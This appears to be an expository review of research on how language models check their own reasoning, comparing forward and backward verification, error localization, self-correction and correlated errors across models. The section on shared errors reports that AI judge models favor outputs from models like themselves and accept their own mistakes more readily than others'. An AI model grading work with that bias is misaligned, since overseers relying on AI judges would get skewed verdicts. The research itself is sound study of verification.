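Suppose BiVerify receives the £75 answer to the pencil problem:

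1. The backward check divides £75 by the discounted price of £0.45 and gets 166.67 pencils, so the answer fails. The model adds the discount but keeps 12 × 15 = 170, which gives £67.50.
2. A second backward check finds that £67.50 pays for exactly 150 pencils. If the plan doesn't continue back to the number of boxes, the answer passes.
3. The forward check starts with 12 × 15, and the software returns 180. The model corrects the solution and gets £72.
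4. A second forward check passes the new solution.

The system has now used its four checks and returns £72. This is the right answer, but this version has never had a backward check, so it hasn't met the system's own standard.

Zou and colleagues tested BiVerify on 170 competition problems with seven settings of DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models, some with extended reasoning on. Of the 1,190 initial answers, 543 were right and 647 were wrong. They also tested versions of BiVerify that used only one kind of check.

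| | Backward only | Forward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy (45.6% before checking) | 54.4% | 61.4% | 65.7% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 119 | 210 | 261 |
| Right answers damaged | 15 | 22 | 22 |

Using both checks corrected 51 more answers than using the forward check alone, without turning more right answers into wrong ones.

One setting accounts for most of the forward check's lead over the backward check. With GPT-5.4 Mini and no extended reasoning, accuracy was initially 22.9%. It rose to 29.4% with the backward check alone and to 70.6% with the forward check, whether alone or combined with the backward check. In the other six settings, the two checks did about equally well, averaging 58.6% for backward only and 59.9% for forward only, and combining them raised the average to 64.9%.

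The forward check may have given GPT-5.4 Mini a chance to do reasoning it had skipped the first time. BiVerify raised accuracy by an average of 29 points across the four settings without extended reasoning, compared with 8 points across the three with it. The strongest setting, a DeepSeek model with extended reasoning, started and finished at 88.8%. But using both checks rather than the forward check alone added about four or five points whether or not the model used extended reasoning.

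In 421 cases, the solution passed the backward check and then the forward check on the first try, and about 81% of these answers were right. This implies that the initial checks flagged about 88% of all the wrong answers (the detection rate) and about 37% of the right ones (the false alarm rate). Most of the false alarms did no lasting harm, because they led only to another check or a revision, and the system damaged only 4% of the right answers in the end.

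### Order and effort in BiVerify

BiVerify's results provide little evidence about reading in reverse, because the backward check doesn't go through the solution from the last step to the first. It compares the answer with the conditions, while the forward check compares each claim with what came before it. Both checks have the same question and software, so the difference between them is in what they compare.

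Extra checking may explain part of the gain. Zou and colleagues limited every version to the same number of rounds, but didn't equalize the number of calls to the model. The full system also required a solution to pass two checks. If the forward-only version required only one, as seems likely, it gave apparently sound solutions less scrutiny. A fairer comparison would require a solution to pass two separate forward checks before being accepted.

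*AgentV-RL*, by Zhang and colleagues, provides direct evidence that repetition can help. Running their verifier several times and combining the scores improved its choice of solutions.

Extra computation doesn't explain BiVerify's advantage over at least one rival, a version of ProgCo that runs its test programs in Python. With one DeepSeek model, BiVerify reached 71.2% accuracy using about 534,000 tokens per problem, while the ProgCo version reached 52.9% using twice as many. Zou and colleagues do not give these token counts for their forward-only and backward-only versions.

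The order of the checks also makes it hard to compare their contributions. In the full system, the backward check always ran first, so it had the first chance to catch the easy errors. It produced a net gain of 199 right answers, compared with 40 for the forward check. When each check ran alone, the forward check did better, with a net gain of 188 compared with 104 for the backward check. Randomly choosing which check runs first would give a better measure of what each contributes.

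The results also don't show how often the two checks correct the same answers. If the backward-only and forward-only versions had made their corrections independently, together they would have corrected about 290 different answers. The full system corrected 261, but the comparison is rough because that system had to divide its four checks between the two directions and could undo its own corrections. It corrected 288 answers at some point, but 27 of them were wrong again by the end.

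### Where an error starts and where it shows

Checking the final answer can show that a solution is wrong without showing where the mistake is, which would help in repairing it. ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K reached 94.6% when Xue and colleagues wrote feedback by hand explaining the conditions it had got wrong, compared with 86.3% when they gave it only the verdict.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that reading forwards until a step fails, as BiVerify's forward check does, can misidentify where an error began. The error's origin, where it enters the solution, may be several steps before its exposure, where a checker can first see that something is wrong.

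One of Wang and colleagues' examples concerns a ten-year-old boy with recently diagnosed diabetes. The second step of the reasoning makes an unsupported claim about the cause. The third and fourth steps, about genes and immune cells, sound plausible. The fifth refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is plainly wrong, because beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. A forward-only verifier called GoV attributed the error to the fifth step. Wang and colleagues' method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), correctly traced it to the second.

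*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction in a prompt that instructs a model to find the step that derailed the reasoning, not just the step where the failure became visible. The prompt also says that the model's answer is wrong, so the model has to locate an error but not decide whether one exists.

PRO starts with two tests of each step in a solution *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ. Step *b*ᵢ passes the incoming test if the problem and the earlier steps support it, and passes the outgoing test if it is a sound basis for *b*ᵢ₊₁. The last step has no successor, so it passes the outgoing test automatically.

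If a step fails the incoming test, PRO treats it as a visible error. If it passes the incoming test but fails the outgoing one, PRO splits that step and the next into smaller parts and checks them again. When a problem remains, the model reads the whole solution and proposes up to five steps where the error might have started. It rewrites each one, tests whether the new version fits the steps around it, and then chooses the most likely origin of the error.

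The outgoing test doesn't catch every error that a forward check misses. In the pencil solution, suppose the incoming test wrongly passes 12 × 15 = 170. The next line, 170 − 20 = 150, follows correctly from 170, so the outgoing test passes too.

Changing the solution slightly, to "12 × 15 = 170; 180 − 20 = 160", creates such a break. A forward checker that has accepted the first line will mark the second as wrong, because 180 seems to have no source. PRO's outgoing test can detect that 170 doesn't support a line that starts with 180. Rewriting the first line as 12 × 15 = 180 repairs the break, which suggests that the error began there.

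The forgotten discount affects the last line, 150 × 0.50 = £75, where the outgoing test does nothing. The incoming test can catch it only by comparing the line with the question. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) found a similar limit when checking steps as models wrote them. Its local checks flagged between 22% and 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model, but such checks can't establish that a solution addresses the intended problem.

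### What a check of earlier steps can't see

Wang and colleagues prove that incoming tests alone can't always identify the first step that fails either the incoming or the outgoing test. Two solutions can pass the incoming test at every step, even though one fails the outgoing test at its first step and the other never fails it. A rule that uses only the incoming results must give the same answer for both solutions, so it will be wrong about at least one.

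They also prove that using both tests never finds the first problem later than using the incoming test alone, because a second test can only add alarms.

These proofs are about alarms, which don't always indicate errors. If the incoming test were perfect and every step passed it, every step would follow from the problem, so none could be false and any outgoing failure would be a false alarm. For example, a correct solution might first calculate that there are 180 pencils and then that each costs £0.45. The second result doesn't follow from the first, so the outgoing test would raise an alarm even though both are correct. The test is still useful in practice because real verifiers make mistakes on the incoming test, and a later step may reveal what they missed.

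The proof also doesn't apply to a checker that reads the whole solution. Someone who has reached the fifth step of the diabetes example can reread the second with the fifth in mind. A language model can do something similar if the whole solution is in its prompt. PRO relies on this when it proposes possible origins.

A model can have the whole solution and still not use it well. Wang and colleagues compared PRO with a single reading of the whole solution on 400 school mathematics solutions. With DeepSeek-V3.2, both methods located the first error in 80.68% of the faulty solutions, but the single reading accepted only 79.27% of the correct solutions, while PRO accepted 95.34%. With the larger of two Qwen models, the single reading located 65.70% of first errors and PRO located 76.81%.

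### How much the outgoing test adds

Wang and colleagues removed parts of PRO to see how much each contributed, using the smaller Qwen model and the same 400 solutions. PRO located 58.94% of first errors without the outgoing test and 68.12% with it. These percentages imply 207 faulty solutions, so the test helped PRO locate 19 more first errors.

The improvement depended on the closer look that follows a failed outgoing test. When the researchers kept the test but removed the closer look, PRO located 50.72% of first errors, fewer than it did without the outgoing test. Used alone, the test seems to have raised too many misleading alarms.

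The outgoing test gives the checker new information, the next step, and also triggers extra work. To separate these effects, researchers could show a forward checker the next step too, or have PRO look more closely at the same number of steps chosen at random. Neither comparison would require reading the solution in reverse. PRO itself goes through the steps from first to last, looking one step ahead.

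PRO's advantage on these solutions varied by model. With the smaller Qwen model, PRO and the forward-only verifier GoV both located 68.12% of first errors. With the other three models, PRO did better by between one and six percentage points. The outgoing test clearly improved PRO, but a different forward-only design could do just as well.

PRO had a clearer lead on longer calculations. In a task called Number Triangle Summation, the researchers could vary the depth of the calculation and planted errors in half the solutions. The table shows the scores with Llama 3.3 70B.

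| Problem size (*N*) | GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.40% | 98.37% |
| 4 | 90.59% | 94.13% |
| 6 | 72.30% | 79.82% |
| 8 | 46.62% | 56.54% |

Wang and colleagues' theory predicts this, because an error in a longer calculation can spread further before anyone notices it. But GoV had almost no room for improvement on the shortest problems, so any useful extra check might have shown an advantage that grew with problem length. The comparison also tests PRO as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from the outgoing test.

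### Better location or more suspicion

The drawback is clearer in the medical results. Wang and colleagues used 225 unaltered pieces of medical reasoning and 225 with a planted error. With the smaller Qwen model, PRO located 40.00% of the errors, compared with 27.56% for GoV. But PRO accepted only 71.11% of the unaltered reasoning, compared with 81.78% for GoV. Some of PRO's gain may therefore come from rejecting more reasoning overall.

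The next table converts the percentages for all four models into counts. Each figure shows how many more cases PRO had than GoV, out of 225.

| | Additional first errors located | Additional false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 4 |

A greater tendency to report errors is a poor explanation for the Llama result, where PRO located 33 more errors and raised only four more false alarms. This explanation is harder to rule out for the other three models, where the increases in located errors and false alarms were similar. Even there, PRO had to identify the step containing the error, which is harder than saying that a solution contains one. Comparing the two methods at the same false alarm rate would show how much of the improvement remains.

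The trade-off also depends on how common errors are. Half of the medical cases contained one, which is probably far more than a checker would see in ordinary use. If only 50 in every 1,000 cases contained an error, switching from GoV to PRO with the smaller Qwen model would locate about 6 more errors and raise about 101 more false alarms. With Llama, it would locate about 7 more errors and raise about 17 more false alarms.

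## Measurements of whether a model's second check shares its first mistakes

Wang and colleagues planted an error in half the medical cases in their tests. A model that checks its own work has to find the errors it tends to make, which may be harder. If it overlooked a discount while solving a problem, it may read the question the same way while checking and overlook the discount again. The most useful measure of a self-check is therefore the share of the model's own errors that it detects, which few studies report.

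### Self-correction since 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticize the answer and then answer again, without tools, an answer key or other outside feedback. The models' accuracy usually fell after they reviewed their answers.

| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
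| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Earlier studies that reported gains had used the answer key to stop the model from revising once it was right. With the key, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3%, so it could often find the right answer on another try, but it couldn't tell on its own which answers to retry.

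Newer models do better on average. As a comparison for BiVerify, Zou and colleagues tested four methods in which a model reviews its work in words, without mathematical tools. The methods raised average accuracy across seven model settings from 45.6% to between 48.8% and 52.2%. But all four lowered the accuracy of the strongest setting, a DeepSeek model with extended reasoning, from 88.8% to between 81.8% and 86.5%.

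A strong model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. The DeepSeek model started with 151 right answers and 19 wrong ones. If a review fixed 30% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones, it would fix about 6 and spoil about 8. GPT-5.4 Mini with extended reasoning started with 86 right and 84 wrong, so the same review would fix about 25 and spoil about 4. In the experiment, GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy rose from 50.6% to at least 60.6% with every method.

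### Agents that test their own solutions

Many current systems do get outside feedback, because they can run the programs they write. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The researchers recreated the state of the computer when each model first had a complete solution. They then ran the official test, which the model had not seen, so they could compare the result with the model's own check.

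| | First solution right | Own errors detected | Right when own check found no error | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 57% |

The models checked nearly every solution, and when they reported an error they were right 93% of the time. But they missed almost 40% of their own errors, so a solution that passed the check had only a 52% chance of being right, compared with 32% before the check.

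Small Qwen models detected a larger share of their own errors than GPT-5.5 did of its own, but this doesn't show that they are better checkers. A weak model's errors probably include many obvious ones, such as a program that won't run. A stronger model avoids most of those, so its remaining errors are harder to find. To compare the models as checkers, researchers would have to give them the same faulty solutions.

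That experiment would also help to explain the misses. If a model misinterprets a task, it may write a test with the same mistake, and its solution will then pass. Other errors may be hard for any checker to find. Luo and colleagues did not have a second model check the same first solutions, so their results can't distinguish these causes. They also used three language models to identify each first solution and classify the check. On a small sample, the best of the three fully matched the human-reviewed labels 87% of the time.

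### An error shown as someone else's

A model might also miss an error because it treats its own words as settled. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the model's own unfinished answer or in a message from the user. Everything else stayed the same. Some of the errors were trivial, such as giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, and others were mistakes in longer mathematical solutions. Tsui measured the difference as

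1 − P(right final answer | error shown as the model's) / P(right final answer | error shown as the user's)

Tsui's measure of the "self-correction blind spot" is 0 if a model recovers equally often from errors shown as its own and errors shown as someone else's, and 1 if it never recovers from errors shown as its own. The average across 14 models without extended reasoning was 0.645. This differs from a shared blind spot, because the model can correct the error when someone else appears to have made it.

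Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average, which also suggests that the models often had the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples in which writers rarely make a mistake and then correct it. Reasoning models learn from many examples of such corrections, and their gap was small or negative, so most of them seem to gain little from seeing an error attributed to someone else.

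The gain was also small for errors that models had made naturally. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and showed them to the same models as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a minimum estimate of the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or had it and failed to use it in both settings. The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, many of which the models might never have made themselves, so it is weak evidence of how much presenting a model's work as someone else's would help in practice.

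### Repeated sampling as re-derivation

A language model can easily re-derive an answer in a different way because it generates text partly at random. The usual method, self-consistency, is to take the most common answer from several attempts. In Huang and colleagues' tests of an early ChatGPT model, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 76.7% with one attempt to 82.5% with three, 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. Having copies of the model debate each other's answers was less accurate for the same number of responses, at 83.2% with six and 83.0% with nine.

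Voting works well against random slips. Suppose a model solves the pencil problem nine times, with a 20% chance of an arithmetic slip on each attempt. If the slips are independent, at least five of the nine answers will be right 98% of the time. Voting does even better if the slips lead to different wrong answers, because the correct answer, £72, can then win with fewer than five votes.

Now suppose the model never makes an arithmetic slip, but the wording of the question leads it to omit the discount and answer £80 on 60% of attempts. That wrong answer wins a vote among nine attempts 73% of the time, and a vote among 101 attempts about 98% of the time. The extra attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen and increase the apparent support for it.

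With enough attempts, a majority vote almost always settles on the answer the model gives most often, so accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which that answer is right. A different kind of check can sometimes raise it further. In Jiang and colleagues' example, 24 of 40 attempts agreed on the same wrong number, and the backward check rejected it.

### Errors that every sample repeats

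Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same mistake. For each trivia or science question, they took a model's most probable answer and generated 15 more with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were the same wrong answer, regardless of wording. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

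Many error detectors look for disagreement between samples. For errors that varied between samples, one such detector ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 82% to 92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, which the model repeats across samples, the rate was 36% to 54%, and guessing would give 50%. A low rate is almost inevitable for these errors because the samples don't disagree.

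*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a larger experiment, using results from 53 participants in a graduate computing course who had collected 50 answers to each of their assigned questions. On a set of difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Those answers were wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% for all its answers, so agreement was almost useless for judging whether GPT-4.1 was right. Agreement was more informative for a smaller version of the model that wrote out a chain of thought. The smaller model was wrong in 42% of all cases and 28% of those with high agreement.

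The participants wrote their own prompts, so Ding could also see whether new wording removed the errors. For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 repeatedly gave a wrong answer to every participant who tested it. The answer key may be wrong for some of these questions, but random slips can't explain the repeated errors.

Changing the order of the options exposed some of the false agreement. Ding ran 48 of the questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, so its responses sometimes seemed to agree on a letter rather than an answer. Repeating the original prompt would not have revealed this. But reordering did not improve GPT-4.1's accuracy, which was 46% in the original order and 39% in the random ones.

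GPT-4.1 is an older model without extended reasoning. Ding still found the problem in a smaller test of newer Claude models, which reason before answering. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test used only 48 questions, with ten answers to each, so the difference between the two models is uncertain.

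### Whether another model makes the same mistakes

Using a different model for the second check should help if its errors differ from the first model's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. They used two public collections of results, HELM with 71 models and a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349.

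| | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is more tempting than the others or because the answer key is wrong. When the key is right, a tempting option is still a problem for re-derivation, because a second model that also chooses it will seem to confirm the first model's mistake.

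If two models each get 20% of questions wrong, independently, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they will agree on a wrong answer for 2.4% of all questions, compared with 1.3% if each chooses at random among three wrong options. The real figure could be higher, because models may also tend to get the same questions wrong, which Kim and colleagues' main measure does not show.

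Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes accuracy into account:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. The similarity measure also uses the probability each model gives each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers.

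All nine judge models that Goel and colleagues tested also gave higher marks to written answers from models more like themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models favored their own output, so a model might prefer its own work to better work by a person.

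Tan and colleagues' results seem more encouraging. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which one Qwen model made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, which counted only the questions that both models got wrong. Both figures would hold if the Llama model got 84 of every 100 such questions right and repeated the Qwen model's answer on 60% of the other 16. A more accurate second model can therefore expose many of the first model's errors, even if it often makes the same mistake when it is wrong.

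*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, November 2026) supports this view. The researchers had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. They also tested probes, simple programs that read a model's internal numbers to predict whether a claim is true. In written answers, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. With probes, the figure fell to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

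Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between the errors of one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. The covariance formula for two passes shows why. If each probe accepts 20% of false claims, the share that both accept is 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. If the probes from different families each accept 22% instead, the second figure rises to 9.3%, and most of the benefit disappears.

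More judges may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two. If every pair of judges has the same correlation *ρ*, a standard formula puts the number of independent judges they are worth at

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges. For nine judges to be worth two, *ρ* must be about 0.44. With that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.3.

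Asking each model about the opposite claim can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they have certainly shared an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, after an adjustment for models' tendency to say yes. This method would not expose the forgotten discount. A model that calculates £80 will accept "the shop receives more than £75" and reject "the shop receives less than £75", so its answers will be consistent even though both are wrong.

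### Omissions that people and models both miss

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people and six models look for flaws in a model's reasoning about moral situations, each presented as a picture with a short text. The researchers took sound chains of thought and removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Each person saw one chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

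| | Omission | Contradiction | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected by people | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| Detected by the six models | 30–68% | 70–94% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound chains, so some of their apparent detections of omissions were probably false alarms. Other people may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to count as an error. Even so, omissions were the hardest flaw for both people and models to detect. They may also be the most common, since Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains that the six models wrote without planted errors.

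The most direct evidence of shared misses comes from a test in which Park and colleagues checked each of 50 chains of each type five times. The checks caught contradictions every time, invented details 95.6% of the time, and omissions 28.4% of the time on average. If the five checks had been independent and all the omissions equally hard to catch, 19% of the omissions would have escaped all five, but 58% did.

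Changing the instructions helped much more. A general request to find errors led to detection of 31% of omissions. A prompt that described the possible types of error raised this to 79%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but the false alarm rate rose to 50%. In 1,000 chains of which 100 had an omission, switching from the second prompt to the third would catch 11 more omissions and produce 270 more false alarms.

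These results suggest that a changed check needs to do more than reverse the steps, because reading them backward still shows only the steps that are there. A better approach is to list the question's conditions before looking at the solution, and then find where the solution uses each one. For the pencil problem, the list would include 12 boxes, 15 pencils per box, 20 discarded pencils, a price of £0.50 and a 10% discount. The faulty solution uses the first four but not the discount, so this check would reveal the omission.

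Park and colleagues did not test this method. A similar one, Xue and colleagues' reconstruction check, caught just over half of the errors that involved conditions. A list will not help if the checker omits the discount from it, though copying conditions from a question is probably easier than noticing that one is missing from a finished solution. A list also won't reveal a necessary step that the question never mentions.

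### What total accuracy can show about shared misses

No published study appears to have tabulated which errors a forward check and a reverse-order or backward check each miss in the same solutions. Ge and colleagues came close with a grammar experiment in which they ran one corrector after another and reported what the pair corrected. But those correctors wrote their output in different directions, and both read the whole sentence.

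In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the backward-only version of BiVerify corrected 119 of the 647 wrong answers, and the forward-only version corrected 210. These totals are consistent with a wide range of overlaps between the two sets of corrections, and the table shows three.

| | No overlap | Independent | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct the answer | 0 | 39 | 119 |
| Only forward corrects it | 210 | 171 | 91 |
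| Only backward corrects it | 119 | 80 | 0 |
| Neither corrects it | 318 | 357 | 437 |

All three columns fit the reported totals. In the first, adding the backward check to the forward check would correct 119 more answers, and in the last it would correct none. The full BiVerify system corrected 51 more answers than the forward-only version, which suggests that the overlap is incomplete. But a second forward check might have corrected some of those answers too.

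Corrections are also an imperfect measure of detection. Luo and colleagues found that agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected, so two checks could find the same errors and still produce different corrections. Accuracy also reflects the errors a review fixes and the right answers it makes wrong.

Researchers could measure the overlap by running two forward checks and one check in a different order on the same solutions, separately and before any revision, and recording which errors each check finds. Suppose each check misses 40 of 100 errors. If the two forward checks miss 30 of the same errors, and the first forward check and the reordered check miss 20 of the same errors, then the reordered check catches 20 of the first check's 40 misses, compared with 10 for the second forward check.

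## Design choices for a model's check of its own work

When a model reviews a document in the conversation that produced it, the model's input still contains the instructions, drafts and reasoning behind the document. A developer can instead start a new session and show the model only the finished work. The code review tool in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) does this by starting its reviewers without the conversation history.

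### Review in a fresh session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of its own work under four conditions. The pieces were code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

| | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
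| Fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |

For a fair comparison, the experiment includes a second review in the same session as a control. On a score that combines the two columns, the fresh review of the work alone did significantly better than that second review (28.6% against 21.7%), but not significantly better than a first review in the original session (27.1%). Song scored each review separately and didn't track which errors a second review caught that the first had missed, so the results don't show how many more errors a developer would catch by following an ordinary review with a fresh one.

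Language may also have affected the results, because the model reviewed in English in the fresh sessions and in Korean, the language of the documents, in the others. Song excluded one of the three runs of the first same-session review because most of its text appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. With that run included, the fresh review would have looked significantly better than a single same-session review.

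Other experiments give clearer support for removing the history. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models were better at telling working code from faulty code in a new context than just after writing it. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), false claims earlier in a conversation made models less accurate. Deleting the history restored their accuracy in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, but keeping it and asking them to check their answers restored accuracy in only three. Length may matter too, since *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that reasoning models used fewer self-checking words when their prompts contained a lot of extra text.

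A fresh session can't remove an error that comes from the problem itself. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers. All six accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors, even though the prompt didn't reveal who had written the answer.

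Re-derivation, in which the models answered again without seeing their first answer, didn't solve this. The new answer matched or was compatible with the original error 79% of the time. A narrower test, used when the two answers differed, worked better. The model worked out which visual detail would settle the matter, and a fresh session reported that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but overturned 12.1% of the right ones. The models accepted far fewer errors on general images than on medical ones, so these rates may not apply elsewhere.

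### The request, the sources and the author's explanation

A checker that sees only an answer can't tell whether the answer contradicts a source. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a system replied that its sources didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A model judging the reply alone found nothing wrong in three attempts. With the sources in its prompt, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

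Kumar and colleagues tested three judges with and without the source. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct items accepted, for which guessing gives 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Showing the source therefore mattered more than paying for a better judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

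Acting on an uninformed check can also make the work worse. In a test of following instructions, models initially met 84% of the constraints. After they revised their work using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task, they met 70%. When they were instead given only an instruction to revise, they met 87%, and when they were given an accurate list of the failures, they met 90%.

A checker that sees only part of the work is especially likely to miss omissions. According to *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of a set of real omissions when it saw just the changes to a program. On a separate set of 15 planted omissions, naming the missing item raised its detection rate from 53% to 100%. But the researchers could name the item because they already knew what was missing, and on real work similar help also made reviewers reject more correct changes.

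In Song's experiment, by contrast, adding the original request seemed to make a fresh review slightly worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Many of the planted errors were wrong facts or contradictions, which a reviewer can find without the request. A designer worried that the work doesn't meet all the requirements has more reason to include the request.

Including the author's explanation is riskier. In one task in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the description of the change both said the code worked as intended. Similarly, the nurse who hears "315 milligrams" before checking a dose has been told what answer to expect.

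A second solution can also mislead a checker. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested models as graders of physics answers. Their average error was 4% to 12% of the available marks when they were given a correct solution or none, and 29% to 60% when they were given a deliberately wrong one. A checker that derives its own answer and compares the work with it runs the same risk if that answer is wrong.

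### More attempts or more checks

A developer can spend the same computation on solving a problem many times and taking the most common answer, or on solving it fewer times and checking each solution. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal cost. If the model writes *S* solutions and checks each one *V* times, the cost is proportional to

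*S*(1 + λ*V*)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. In one of their settings λ was 2, so a solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65 solutions without any.

Voting was better on small budgets. The table shows how much computation the checking method needed, as a multiple of what voting used.

| Model and problems | To match voting | To beat it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
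| Llama 3.1 8B, school competitions | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, school competitions | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, school competitions | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, a harder competition | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

For the small Llama model, voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and checking became worthwhile only with more computation than that required. Checking helped more on hard problems. Better checkers lower the threshold, since a model trained to verify needed up to 16 times less computation than one only instructed to.

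Singhi and colleagues found that even with large compute budgets, it is best to increase the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution. They estimate that a developer with ten times the compute should have the model generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

A separate check may add less when a model already checks its work as it goes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from two older families. Using the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models to verify their own answers brought almost no improvement, but using them to verify answers from other model families brought more.

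One way to save computation is to check only when several attempts disagree. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this with four attempts per problem in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. They skipped the check on 74% of school mathematics problems, but on only 10% of a harder set, where 46% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Similarly, in *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that when ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. Checking only disagreements is therefore a sensible way to save computation on easy problems but not on hard ones.

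### When a check should overrule a vote

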